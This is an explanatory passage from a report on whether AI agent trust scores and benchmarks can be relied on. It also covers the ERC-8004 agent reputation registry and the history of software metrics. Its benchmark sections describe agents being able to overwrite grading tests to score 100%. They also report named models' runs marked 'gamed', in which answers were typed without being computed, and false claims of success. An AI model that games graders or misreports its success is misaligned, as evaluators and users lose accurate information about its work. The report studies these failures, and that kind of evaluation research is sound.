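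The other errors work in different ways:

- SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive that agents could nevertheless overwrite. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that had passed and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
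- OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its section on the Chrome browser, and the score of one agent was 28 points too low as a result.

Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer cases show that an agent could earn undeserved credit, but the score of an agent that didn't exploit the grading might be about right. The figures for KernelBench, OSWorld and CVE-Bench come from work that real agents had done. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair the grading in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills. One of its graders had looked for a particular command in a database log without checking that it had run, which inflated success rates by 32.5%.

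The benchmarks were popular despite these errors. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately chosen ones that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at conferences. As with Humanity's Last Exam, wide use did not guarantee that anyone had checked the measure carefully. The researchers could find the errors, and measure many of them, because the tasks and grading code were public. Outsiders can't do the same for a closed score such as AURA.

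### Five agents and four checks

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* examines whether individual results can be trusted. Researchers at the data company Centific ran five AI models as agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They re-ran the grader on each agent's saved work, traced each correct answer to its source, and compared the agent's final message with the grader's verdict. They also ran tasks five times to see whether the result stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail). They marked a run as "gamed" if the task called for a computation and the agent had typed the answer without reading or computing it anywhere.

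The repeat runs compared all five agents on 50 of the tasks. Of the agents' 84 recorded passes on these tasks, only 19 (22.6%) cleared every check.

| Agent's model | Tasks that changed band over five runs | Runs marked "gamed" | Runs with a false claim of success | Passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 10% | 18% | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 14% | 57% | 4 of 15 |
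| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | 39% | 36% | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 51% | 41% | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 26% | 28% | 1 of 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent of the five but had the most runs marked as gamed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second fewest gamed runs and was the least consistent. An average could rank either one higher, depending on the weights. The researchers avoid choosing weights by requiring a result to pass every check, so a good result on one can't make up for failing another. This is stricter than *AgentAudit*'s cap, which applies only when the security score falls below 30.

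The strictness of the checks explains part of the low pass rate. For example, a pass counts as a failure if the task's grader can't run offline, which is true of 11 of the 108 tasks. Excluding those passes raises the share that cleared every check only to 25.7%. The result also depends only partly on AI judges. The re-grading and the repeat runs, which use fixed rules for the final verdict, rejected 50 of the 84 passes by themselves.

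The labels "gamed" and "false" describe what happened and don't establish that an agent meant to cheat or lie. People checked every gamed verdict for two of the models by hand and agreed with all of them, so false accusations seem to be rare. To test for missed cases, the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean. The method caught 36 of 38 when the answer just appeared, but only two of 45 when code had written it, so it would usually miss an agent that hid a made-up number inside a script.

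### How unstable is the instability?

The share of tasks that changed band, which ranged from 18% to 46%, is the most direct evidence so far on the reliability of agent scores, but the 46% figure is doubtful. It comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which changed band on 23 of the 50 tasks in the table. Those 50 were a random sample from a set of 87, and in a separate round of repeat runs on all 87, with the same set-up, the model changed band on 25.3%. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have changed band. Five runs are apparently too few to measure instability well, which the researchers acknowledge, and they report both figures.

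The larger round shows what one run can hide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. The researchers also divided the variation in its scores into differences between tasks, with a variance of 0.143, and differences between runs of the same task, with a variance of 0.040. The share that reflects real differences between tasks is

0.143 / (0.143 + 0.040) = 0.78

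so a little over a fifth of the variation came from which run somebody happened to record.

When repeat runs did not confirm a recorded pass, they were worse on average, and when they did not confirm a recorded failure, they were better. Chance would produce this pattern. If an agent passes a task half the time and the record shows a pass, later runs can only match it or fall short. Over all the tasks the two effects cancelled out, and the average score moved by 0.03 or less. An average over many tasks can therefore be fairly reliable even when many of the individual results are not. This is more reassuring for a score that summarises hundreds of runs than for *AgentAudit*, which ran nine tasks once each. If its tasks were as unstable as these, two to four of the nine would change band over five runs.

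The results also depend on the benchmark. The researchers applied the same checks to public leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, by five models, two of them from the original five. Of 180 recorded passes, 76 (42.2%) cleared every check, and instability was the main reason the others failed. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on Agents' Last Exam were marked as gamed, but none of its passes on Terminal-Bench were. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent was more honest on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench tasks mostly require working code, so they offer few answers to copy or invent, and the check for gaming wasn't designed to catch code written only to satisfy the tests. A trust score based on one of these benchmarks would therefore give a very different impression of the same model than a score based on the other.

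The Terminal-Bench exercise comes close to independent replication, the third rung of the ladder. Outsiders re-ran the grading of published results and compared the outcomes. They could do this because the leaderboard included the full records of the runs, not just the totals.

### Safety or general ability?

A score can be stable and agree with its rivals because they all measure the same wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in safety benchmarks. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it. Many correlated strongly. A company could therefore train a larger model, get better results on those benchmarks, and announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Other benchmarks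 were largely unrelated to capability, and on tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous.

Those models were from 2024 and answered questions rather than acting as agents. The Trust Layer results allow a rough check on newer ones. If trustworthiness simply followed capability, agents that passed more tasks would also have a larger share of passes that hold up. They tend to, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 on both benchmarks, but with only five agents, a correlation that high would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

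The individual checks are more informative. On the 97 tasks with a grader that could run offline, Claude Opus 5 had 22 recorded passes and GPT-5.6 Sol had 21. The researchers marked one of Claude Opus 5's passes as gamed, and ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the check found a difference between two models with almost equal benchmark scores. Makers of trust scores could look for similar differences by publishing a plain measure of capability next to each score, much as researchers learned to compare software complexity metrics with program length. If adding the trust score doesn't predict later failures any better than the capability measure does alone, buyers may as well use the capability measure, which they probably already have.

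## Observation of a public reputation registry for agents

The blockchain standard ERC-8004 lets anyone register an agent or rate one. It has been in use since January 2026, long enough for researchers to study how people use it.

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in sync, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. Anyone can read it for free. Adding an entry costs a small fee and requires an account, called a wallet. Wallets are free to create and don't include the owner's name, so one person can have thousands.

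De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), the standard's authors came from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the wallet company MetaMask, and by September 2026 it was running on more than twenty blockchain networks.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, what it does and where other software can reach it. The file is stored outside the registry, and the owner can leave the link blank. The owner can also sell the entry, and Singh warns that the agent's reputation then passes to the buyer.

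Any wallet can post a numerical rating of any agent to the reputation registry, with up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality", and a link to further details, such as a receipt. Only the agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. The registry can average ratings on request but gives no agent an official score.

The validation registry lets an agent ask a named validator to check a piece of work. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. It might redo the work, after putting down a deposit that it loses if it lies, or confirm that secure hardware ran the right program.

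ERC-8004 is therefore not another trust score. It is a shared format for the raw material of scores.

### Who registered

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, so their entries were little more than a number. The share was 37% on Base and 9% on BSC.

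Only about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base. The count includes every listed service, whether or not it worked, although the abstract describes them as "live". When the analytics company ASPERN tried to contact 2,579 hosts of agent services, 683 (26%) answered, according to its October 2026 figures. The number of working agents in May was probably well below 12,000.

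A few people also made a large share of the registrations. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents on that network, which all appeared within 7.7 hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, and ten of them held just over half of the agents. Liu found links to files for 2,144 of the agents, but could retrieve and read only 72 of the files.

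On BSC, 83% of agents had a valid file and ownership was much less concentrated, which makes it look healthier. However, 49,187 registrations, more than a quarter of all the agents in Xiong and colleagues' data, use the same stock description of a trading agent, and nearly all of them are on BSC.

Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. A platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate wallets. A developer may also reserve an identity before the agent is ready, but few of the blank entries seem to be such reservations. On Ethereum, 92% of the owners who added a link after registering did so within a day, so an entry still blank after a week will probably stay blank.

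### Four conditions for a trust signal

Xiong and colleagues then asked whether a stranger could use an agent's average rating to decide whether to trust it. They set four conditions:

- Commensurability: the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- Robustness: a few hostile ratings can't move the average wherever they like.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
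- Economic soundness: manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The average rating failed all four.

**Commensurability.** Reviewers can post almost any number under any label. On Ethereum, 19 ratings carry the label "review". Their median is 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Suppose three people give an agent 5, 5 and 4 out of 5, and a fourth gives it 80 out of 100. As percentages these are 100, 100, 80 and 80, with an average of 90. The registry would calculate

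(5 + 5 + 4 + 80) / 4 = 23.5

which is worse than the average of an agent that got 40 out of 100 from everybody. Taking the median doesn't help, because the median is 5.

Other entries aren't ratings. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 report revenue. All 2,946 entries labelled "trade" on the same network are zeros, which probably mean "no" rather than "terrible". A buyer can ask for the average under a single label, but the average for "review" still mixes the two scales used under that label.

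Agents rated on two networks provide a rough check on whether the average ratings measure anything stable. For 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the rank correlation between the two averages was 0.05, or almost none. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. With so little variation on BSC, even good ratings might have correlated only weakly, so this result is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. But the narrow range also means that a buyer on BSC could hardly have used the scores to choose between these agents.

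**Robustness.** Suppose an agent has five honest ratings of 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94. Both the mean and the median are 91. Someone who dislikes the agent then posts a rating of −455, which the registry allows. The mean becomes

(455 − 455) / 6 = 0

while the median slips only to 90.5. Even with four such ratings the median would be 88. The attacker would need five, as many as the honest reviewers posted, to drag it below every honest rating.

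Additional honest ratings do little to protect the mean, because an attacker can post a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

A fixed range from 0 to 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, the number of perfect ratings it needs to reach a target *τ* is

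*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 perfect ratings to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this to the labels that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, and found that the typical agent needed only one. Most agents have few ratings, so each new one counts for a lot.

The researchers recommend a median or a trimmed mean, along with a limit on each reviewer's influence. The limit matters at least as much as the median, because a reviewer who submits most of an agent's ratings can set the median. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

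**Groundedness.** A rating can include a payment receipt or a reference to a task, but it doesn't have to. On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings had neither, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100.0% on BSC.

Reviewers might have dealt with the agents without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents commonly use for payments. Only 6.2% had, even though a payment to anyone counted, not just to the agent under review. The check would miss reviewers who used a free service or paid in some other way, so it shows that almost nobody can verify these ratings, but not that all of them are invented.

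**Economic soundness.** Posting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among the agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute any payments, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. This ratio gives a sense of scale, but an agent's past income is not what an attacker would gain from one fake rating. With typical earnings that low, few people had a strong reason to attack the ratings or to check them.

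### Finding the Sybil reviewers

A new wallet is empty, so someone must send it money before its owner can pay the fee for posting a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and who first funded that sender. If the trails of several reviewers led back to the same wallet, on one network or across several, they flagged those reviewers as Sybils.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
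|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three networks, about 6,000 agents kept at least one rating. That is 3.5% of all those registered.

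Some groups of reviewers are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 wallets did nothing afterwards. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that network. Most of those ratings were exactly 70.

A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets. Cryptocurrency exchanges send money to thousands of unrelated customers from the same few wallets. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, but that rule wouldn't exclude an exchange that pays its customers from an ordinary wallet. A company that gives new users a few cents to cover their fees would also make them look like one person. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, sensibly call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns.

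The payment receipts give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings came with proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a receipt is weak evidence because nobody verifies it. But they traced 669 of the receipts, and 668 led to real payments into an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the work is done. So at least about 600 of the flagged ratings were backed by real payments. Either somebody moved money between their own wallets, or the method flagged some real customers.

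The method also misses Sybils whose operator funds each wallet from a different source or pays through a smart contract. The operator of the 80 wallets on Base used a contract, and the researchers found the pattern only by tracing those payments separately.

"Sybil" also implies an attempt to cheat, which the scores only partly support. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BSC, and barely changed it on Base. The BSC group that kept giving 70s might be an automated rating service not intended as fraud. Its ratings would still be a poor basis for trust, since what look like 20 separate opinions may be only one.

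The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the broader finding doesn't depend on them. In ASPERN's October figures, which don't use the funding method, ten wallets had written 42% of all ratings, and 81% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

### What the designers intended

The designers never offered the plain average as a trust signal. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft from before the launch, they wrote that Sybil attacks were still possible and that they expected many others to build reputation systems on top of the registry. They saw the registry's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. The guide to the code in Chain.Love's *ERC-8004* explains that anyone requesting an average from the live version must supply a list of reviewers to include. Singh adds that people in early discussions of the proposal feared a single official score would encourage monopoly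 and gaming.

Xiong and colleagues were testing a use that the designers had warned against, as their paper acknowledges. The designers' answer, that buyers should list trustworthy reviewers, is less helpful to a buyer, because knowing which reviewers to trust is much the same problem as knowing which agents to trust. The designers expected services that rate reviewers to solve this, but the researchers found that no such services existed yet.

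The designers also dropped two safeguards before the launch. In the earlier draft, every score had to be between 0 and 100, and an agent had to authorise each reviewer in advance. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from ruining an agent's average for a fraction of a cent. But it would also have let an agent refuse its critics and approve its own fake reviewers, so there was a good case for dropping it. The case for dropping the fixed scale is weaker. Removing it let developers record response times and revenue as well as ratings, but the designers could have added a separate field for those.

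Several developers have begun building scores on top of the registry, each of them different. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one describes AgentBond, which scores agents on completed jobs and lost deposits. Another proposes a measure from 0 to 1000 that loses value with age. Helixa, a service, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own "Cred Score" from 0 to 100. The shared format has not led these developers to agree on a score, and it may have made new scores easier to build.

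### Changes since May 2026

The rating rules that Singh described in September were the same ones Xiong and colleagues had studied, and the standard was still a draft. The researchers had shared their findings with the Ethereum team and worked its comments into the paper. Their recommendations included fixing a unit and range for each label and requiring evidence of an interaction, but neither change appears in Singh's account.

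The validation registry has made even less progress. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks, where nothing of value changes hands. When the standard launched on another network in June, 0G Labs (2026) announced only the identity and reputation registries. By September, according to Singh, the designers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware, and teams that needed checks were arranging them with individual providers.

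This delay matters because validation was supposed to cover the riskiest work. The designers wanted security to rise with the stakes, from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. For now, the shared system offers only the security suited to low-stakes tasks. Even with a working validation registry, the buyer would still have to decide whether the validator is honest. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, notes that a single validator could take a bribe or collude with the agent, and proposes using a network of independent validators.

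### What eBay's ratings had behind them

eBay users can leave feedback only after a sale, so a fake rating requires at least a fake sale, which takes time and incurs fees. This doesn't prevent fraud, as the sellers of the fake painting showed when they praised each other, but it makes a thousand fake reviews much more expensive than the $2.70 they cost on Base.

Buyers also acted on eBay's ratings. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood, 2006) reports a field experiment with an established seller of vintage postcards. The seller offered matched lots under the usual name, which had a long record of good feedback, and under new names with almost no feedback. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when the seller used the established name. In a smaller test with new sellers, one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would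 pay.

The same person sold all the postcards, so the buyers who paid extra got nothing better. The experiment shows that people relied on eBay's ratings, but not that the ratings were accurate. This reliance puts eBay's system on the fourth rung of the ladder of adoption, where a measure changes decisions.

The same design would work for agents. A developer could offer one agent under two identities, one with a good record and one without, and see which got more orders. The evidence on ERC-8004 is much weaker. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations, after some adjustments. Good ratings might attract customers, but busy agents might also collect more praise, or their owners might be more inclined to buy it. Xiong and colleagues leave open whether manipulated ratings have cost anybody money.

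### Why registrations are a poor measure of adoption

When the standard went live, its co-author Davide Crapis posted that it had more than 10,000 registrations on the test network (quoted in Live Bitcoin News, *ERC-8004 mainnet launch*). By October 2026, ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, while Zhang and colleagues reported more than 550,000 agents for blockchain markets. They probably counted different sets of networks, but the gap is too large to quote either number as the size of the market.

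Growth in registrations is also a poor measure of growth in usable agents. ASPERN's total is more than five times the May total, but its count of agents with a readable file (203,619) is only about twice the May count of agents with a valid file (roughly 98,000). The two counts cover different networks and use slightly different tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that most of the new entries, like many of the old ones, have no usable file.

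Even a perfect count of working agents would not measure independent adoption of a trust signal. The people who register agents want others to trust them, but independent adoption depends on the people who decide whom to trust, and they don't need to register anything. Reading a blockchain is free and leaves no entry, so researchers can't see whether a buyer checks an agent's ratings before paying, even if every rating is public.

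Payments leave a better record. If agents with good ratings later won more business from unrelated buyers, that would be some evidence that buyers used the ratings. But many agents share a wallet, and others receive their money through an escrow service that doesn't record which registered agent earned it, so Xiong and colleagues could link only some of the payments to particular agents. ERC-8004 has clearly achieved outside use of its identity format, by platforms such as Nookplot that had their own reasons to number their agents.

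## Case history of software quality metrics

ERC-8004 is less than a year old, too young to show which scores will last. Programmers have been scoring software since the late 1960s and have decades of fault records to check their scores against. Their problem resembles that of someone judging an unfamiliar agent, because they want to know, before anyone relies on a program, which parts of it will fail.

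### From lines of code to object-oriented metrics

The first popular metric was the number of lines of code. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999), a review of the field's first three decades, found that companies were routinely using line counts by the late 1960s. These companies measured productivity in lines per programmer per month and quality in faults per thousand lines.

Line counts depend heavily on the programming language. Suppose one team writes a payroll program in assembly language, which spells out each step the processor takes, and the program has 10,000 lines and 10 faults. Another team writes the same program in a more compact language, with 2,000 lines and 5 faults. The first has 1 fault per thousand lines and the second has 2.5, so the program with twice as many faults gets the better score.

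From the mid-1970s, researchers proposed replacements for earlier metrics. Halstead calculated complexity from the symbols in the code, and McCabe from the decisions in it. Albrecht's function points measured size by what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces, so that the result wouldn't depend on the programming language.

In 1994, Chidamber and Kemerer published six metrics for object-oriented programs. Programmers build these from classes, which are units that bundle data with the functions (called methods) that use it. A class can also inherit methods from a parent class. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, define the six roughly as follows:

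- Weighted methods per class: the number of methods, which researchers may weight by complexity.
- Depth of inheritance tree: the number of levels of parent classes above the class.
- Number of children: the number of classes that inherit from it.
- Coupling between objects: the number of other classes that it uses or that use it.
- Response for a class: the number of its own methods plus those they call directly.
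- Lack of cohesion in methods: the number of pairs of methods that share no data, minus the number that share some, with a minimum of zero.

Most of these metrics are based on the idea that a class with many connections is harder to understand, so programmers make more mistakes in it. This is plausible but needs testing.

### How McCabe's number works

In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) objected to the common practice of limiting the length of each module, a self-contained part of a program. IBM's limit was 50 lines, but 50 lines can hold 25 consecutive "if" statements. Since the program can follow or skip each one, there could be 2²⁵ routes through the code, or about 33.5 million, which is too many to test. McCabe proposed counting only a basic set of routes that can be combined to produce all the others. The size of that set is the cyclomatic number.

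To calculate it, draw the program as a diagram with a node for each block of code and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate diagrams, the number is

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*

Here is a short function that works out the price of posting a parcel:

```
price = 5
if weight > 10:
    price = price + 3
if express and weight < 30:
    price = price * 2
return price
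```

The program has six blocks: the starting price with the first test, the surcharge, the test for express delivery, the test for a weight under 30, the doubling, and the return. Eight possible jumps connect them. Cyclomatic complexity, *v*, is the number of jumps minus the number of blocks, plus two for each separate diagram. There is one diagram here, so *v* = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4.

A quicker method is to count the conditions and add one. This function has three conditions, which again gives 4. Counting "express and weight < 30" as one condition instead of two would give 3, so two tools can report different values of McCabe's number for the same code. Adding a hundred lines with no decisions would leave the number at 4.

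McCabe advised programmers to keep each module's cyclomatic complexity to 10 or below, a limit he called reasonable "but not magical". The early evidence that the measure tracked reliability was thin. McCabe received 24 subroutines from a graphics system, ten of which scored between 16 and 64, and found that their order by complexity closely matched the project team's ranking by reliability. But the team had chosen those subroutines because they were troublesome, and a ranking by length might have matched just as well.

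### What companies kept

By 1999, Fenton and Neil's research centre had a database of over 1,600 papers on software metrics, and there were at least 40 books on the subject. Yet they found only three kinds of metric in wide industrial use: lines of code, defect counts, and McCabe's number. Function points were also used, but less widely. All of these date from the 1970s or earlier. The list is Fenton and Neil's informed judgement, based on the published literature and their own consulting experience rather than a survey.

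Some academic metrics were no use to large companies because they worked only on small programs or relied on quantities that nobody could measure in practice. Many also described details of the code, but managers wanted to know how to improve the way their teams worked.

Measurement also took time. Fenton and Neil found that it typically added 4% to 8% to a project's costs. For ten programmers working for a year, that is roughly five to ten months of one person's time, and measurement was among the first things teams dropped when a deadline slipped. Simple metrics were easier to use, because a computer can count lines or decisions automatically and people can picture a program of 100 lines. But ease of use doesn't explain why the financial industry adopted function points, which are hard to count properly.

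In the United States, the main reason companies started measuring was the Capability Maturity Model, which grades organisations on how well they manage software development. To reach the higher grades, a company had to show that it used metrics. Fenton and Neil call a metrics programme a "grudge purchase", which companies make when things are going badly or an outside assessor expects it. There was almost no convincing evidence that these programmes had long-term benefits. This fits Porter's account of numbers as a defence against outside pressure. A company that mainly needed to show an assessor that it measured something would have had good reason to choose the cheapest measure.

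Some companies did act on the results. Hewlett-Packard required programmers to redesign any module with a McCabe number above 16, without convincing evidence that 16 was the right limit. None of the seven agent trust scores is known to have achieved similar independent adoption.

### Testing metrics against the wrong faults

Most researchers who tested complexity metrics checked whether they predicted the faults found before release. Users care about the faults that remain after release, which may be in different parts of the code. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) compared faults found before and after release in two releases of a large commercial system. Most of the faults found before release were in modules with no recorded faults afterwards. A metric that predicted pre-release faults well could therefore have flagged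 the modules that were most reliable in use.

Fenton and Neil suggest that the missing factor was testing effort. A module with 40 known faults may have been tested thoroughly enough to find nearly all its faults, while a module with two may have barely been tested. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on testing effort, so they couldn't check this.

Two other teams repeated the study on telecommunications software. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, examined three projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, examined five releases of a product from Ericsson. Both got very different results from the original:

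| Study | Share of pre-release faults in modules with no later faults |
|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 93%, 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

The original study recorded later faults for the first year of operation and the replications for less, but this doesn't explain the gap. A longer record could only have lowered the replications' percentages, because a module with no later faults might still have acquired one. Module size may explain some of the gap. The largest modules in the second replication were more than five times the size of the largest in the original, and a very large module is less likely to stay free of faults. However, Galinac Grbac and colleagues also found that modules with more faults before release tended to have more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88.

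Fenton and Ohlsson's pattern is therefore not a general rule, but early faults are still a risky substitute for late ones because the relationship between them varied so much. Makers of agent trust scores would face the same risk if they validated their scores on failures in a test environment, especially if developers tested some agents much harder than others.

One of the original findings did hold up. In all three studies, the 20% of modules with the most pre-release faults contained 60% to 80% of all such faults. That is a good reason to look for the worst modules, but it doesn't provide a metric for finding them in advance.

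### When a metric measures size

Longer code has more places for mistakes, and it also tends to have more methods, connections and decisions. A metric could therefore seem to predict faults only because it rises with length. El Emam and colleagues show how with an invented example of 220 classes, half of them with high coupling:

| | High coupling: faulty classes | Low coupling: faulty classes |
|---|---|---|
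| All classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

In the top row, coupling predicts faults only because large classes have more faults and usually have high coupling. The odds of a fault in that row are 91 to 19 with high coupling and 19 to 91 with low coupling, an odds ratio of 22.9. Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to the odds.

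El Emam and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 174 real classes from a telecommunications framework. Users had run into faults in 70 of them. At first, the results agreed with earlier studies supporting the metrics. An increase of one standard deviation in coupling was associated with 39% higher odds of a fault, and the same increase in response for a class with 84% higher odds. When the researchers added lines of code to the model, the figure for coupling fell to 2%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The links to faults also disappeared for response for a class and the other metrics that had shown one.

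AI safety benchmarks that mostly track general capability have a similar problem. However, the study covered only one system, and 174 classes are not many for separating the effect of size from that of a metric such as response for a class, which had a 0.88 correlation with size. The researchers checked whether this overlap made their estimates unstable and found no sign that it did.

In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, Evanco (2003) objected to treating size as a confounder, an outside factor that creates a misleading link. A confounder has to come before what it distorts, but developers can measure many of these metrics at least as early as size. Evanco also argued that adding size to a model of defects can make the model inconsistent.

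The first point matters if a tangled design leads programmers to write longer classes, which have more faults. Size would then be part of how coupling causes faults, and controlling for it would hide a real effect. A manager deciding whether to reduce coupling would need to know this, but one who only wants to find the riskiest classes can just count lines, unless there is no code yet and only the design can be measured.

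Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, re-examined the issue with 23 systems and better statistical methods. They tested whether class size mediated the link between each metric and defects. It did so consistently only for coupling between objects, though not in every system, and results for the other metrics were mixed. They therefore advise researchers to test for a size effect in their own data instead of always controlling for it.

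Their results weaken El Emam and colleagues' general claim but don't show that the metrics are useful. If size doesn't explain a metric's link to defects in some system, the metric may be measuring something useful, or it may have had little link to defects in that system to begin with. A result from one system may also not hold in the next, which makes it hard to choose a metric.

### Today's tools disagree

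Software tools now calculate dozens of these metrics automatically. Nilson, Antinyan and Gren (2019), in *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?*, found more than 130 tools and examined six of them closely. The six offered 307 metrics in total, counting a metric once for each tool that included it. Only 13 met the researchers' standard for validation, and none of those 13 were among the 59 metrics offered by SonarQube, a widely used tool.

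The standard required studies to link a metric consistently to an outcome such as defects, and programmers had to be able to improve the code by changing the metric. Nilson and colleagues excluded lines of code and McCabe's number because they failed the second requirement, although both are related to defects. But they accepted coupling between objects and response for a class, even though the links between these two metrics and faults had disappeared when El Emam and colleagues accounted for size.

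In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) tested whether metrics measure what their names suggest. They looked for groups of metrics that rise and fall together, first in one large Java project and then in 22 others. A cohesion metric that moves with size metrics, for instance, is probably measuring size, and one version of Chidamber and Kemerer's lack-of-cohesion metric did move with size. Of 63 metrics from three tools, 24 passed, 20 failed because they belonged to the wrong group or to none, and the results for the other 19 were inconclusive.

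Even metrics with the same name and a simple definition can differ between tools. Measuring the depth of the inheritance tree should just require counting levels, but one tool's results correlated at only 0.27 and 0.33 with those of two other tools. According to *Evaluation of Software Product Quality Metrics*, a 2020 review, most tools include the Chidamber and Kemerer metrics, but each calculates them in its own way, which likely explains the weak correlations.

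*On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (Lefever, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compares six tools on 14,795 files from ten open-source projects, using the tools' lists of the 20 worst files in each project. On average, the lists of the largest files shared 16 to 20 files, and the lists of the most complex files shared 11 to 14. After the researchers adjusted for file length, the tools' lists of problem files barely overlapped.

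Lefever and colleagues also checked the tools against each project's history of changes and bug fixes. Apart from size and complexity, measures based only on the code were at best weakly related to either. Measures that used records of which files had changed together did better. They conclude that most of the measures are no more informative than "big files are bad."

Research conclusions can hold even when measurement tools disagree. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) used four tools to extract data on how people worked together on software projects. The metrics never matched exactly, but the conclusions of two out of three earlier studies held with all four tools. The differences came mostly from reasonable choices by the tools' developers rather than bugs.

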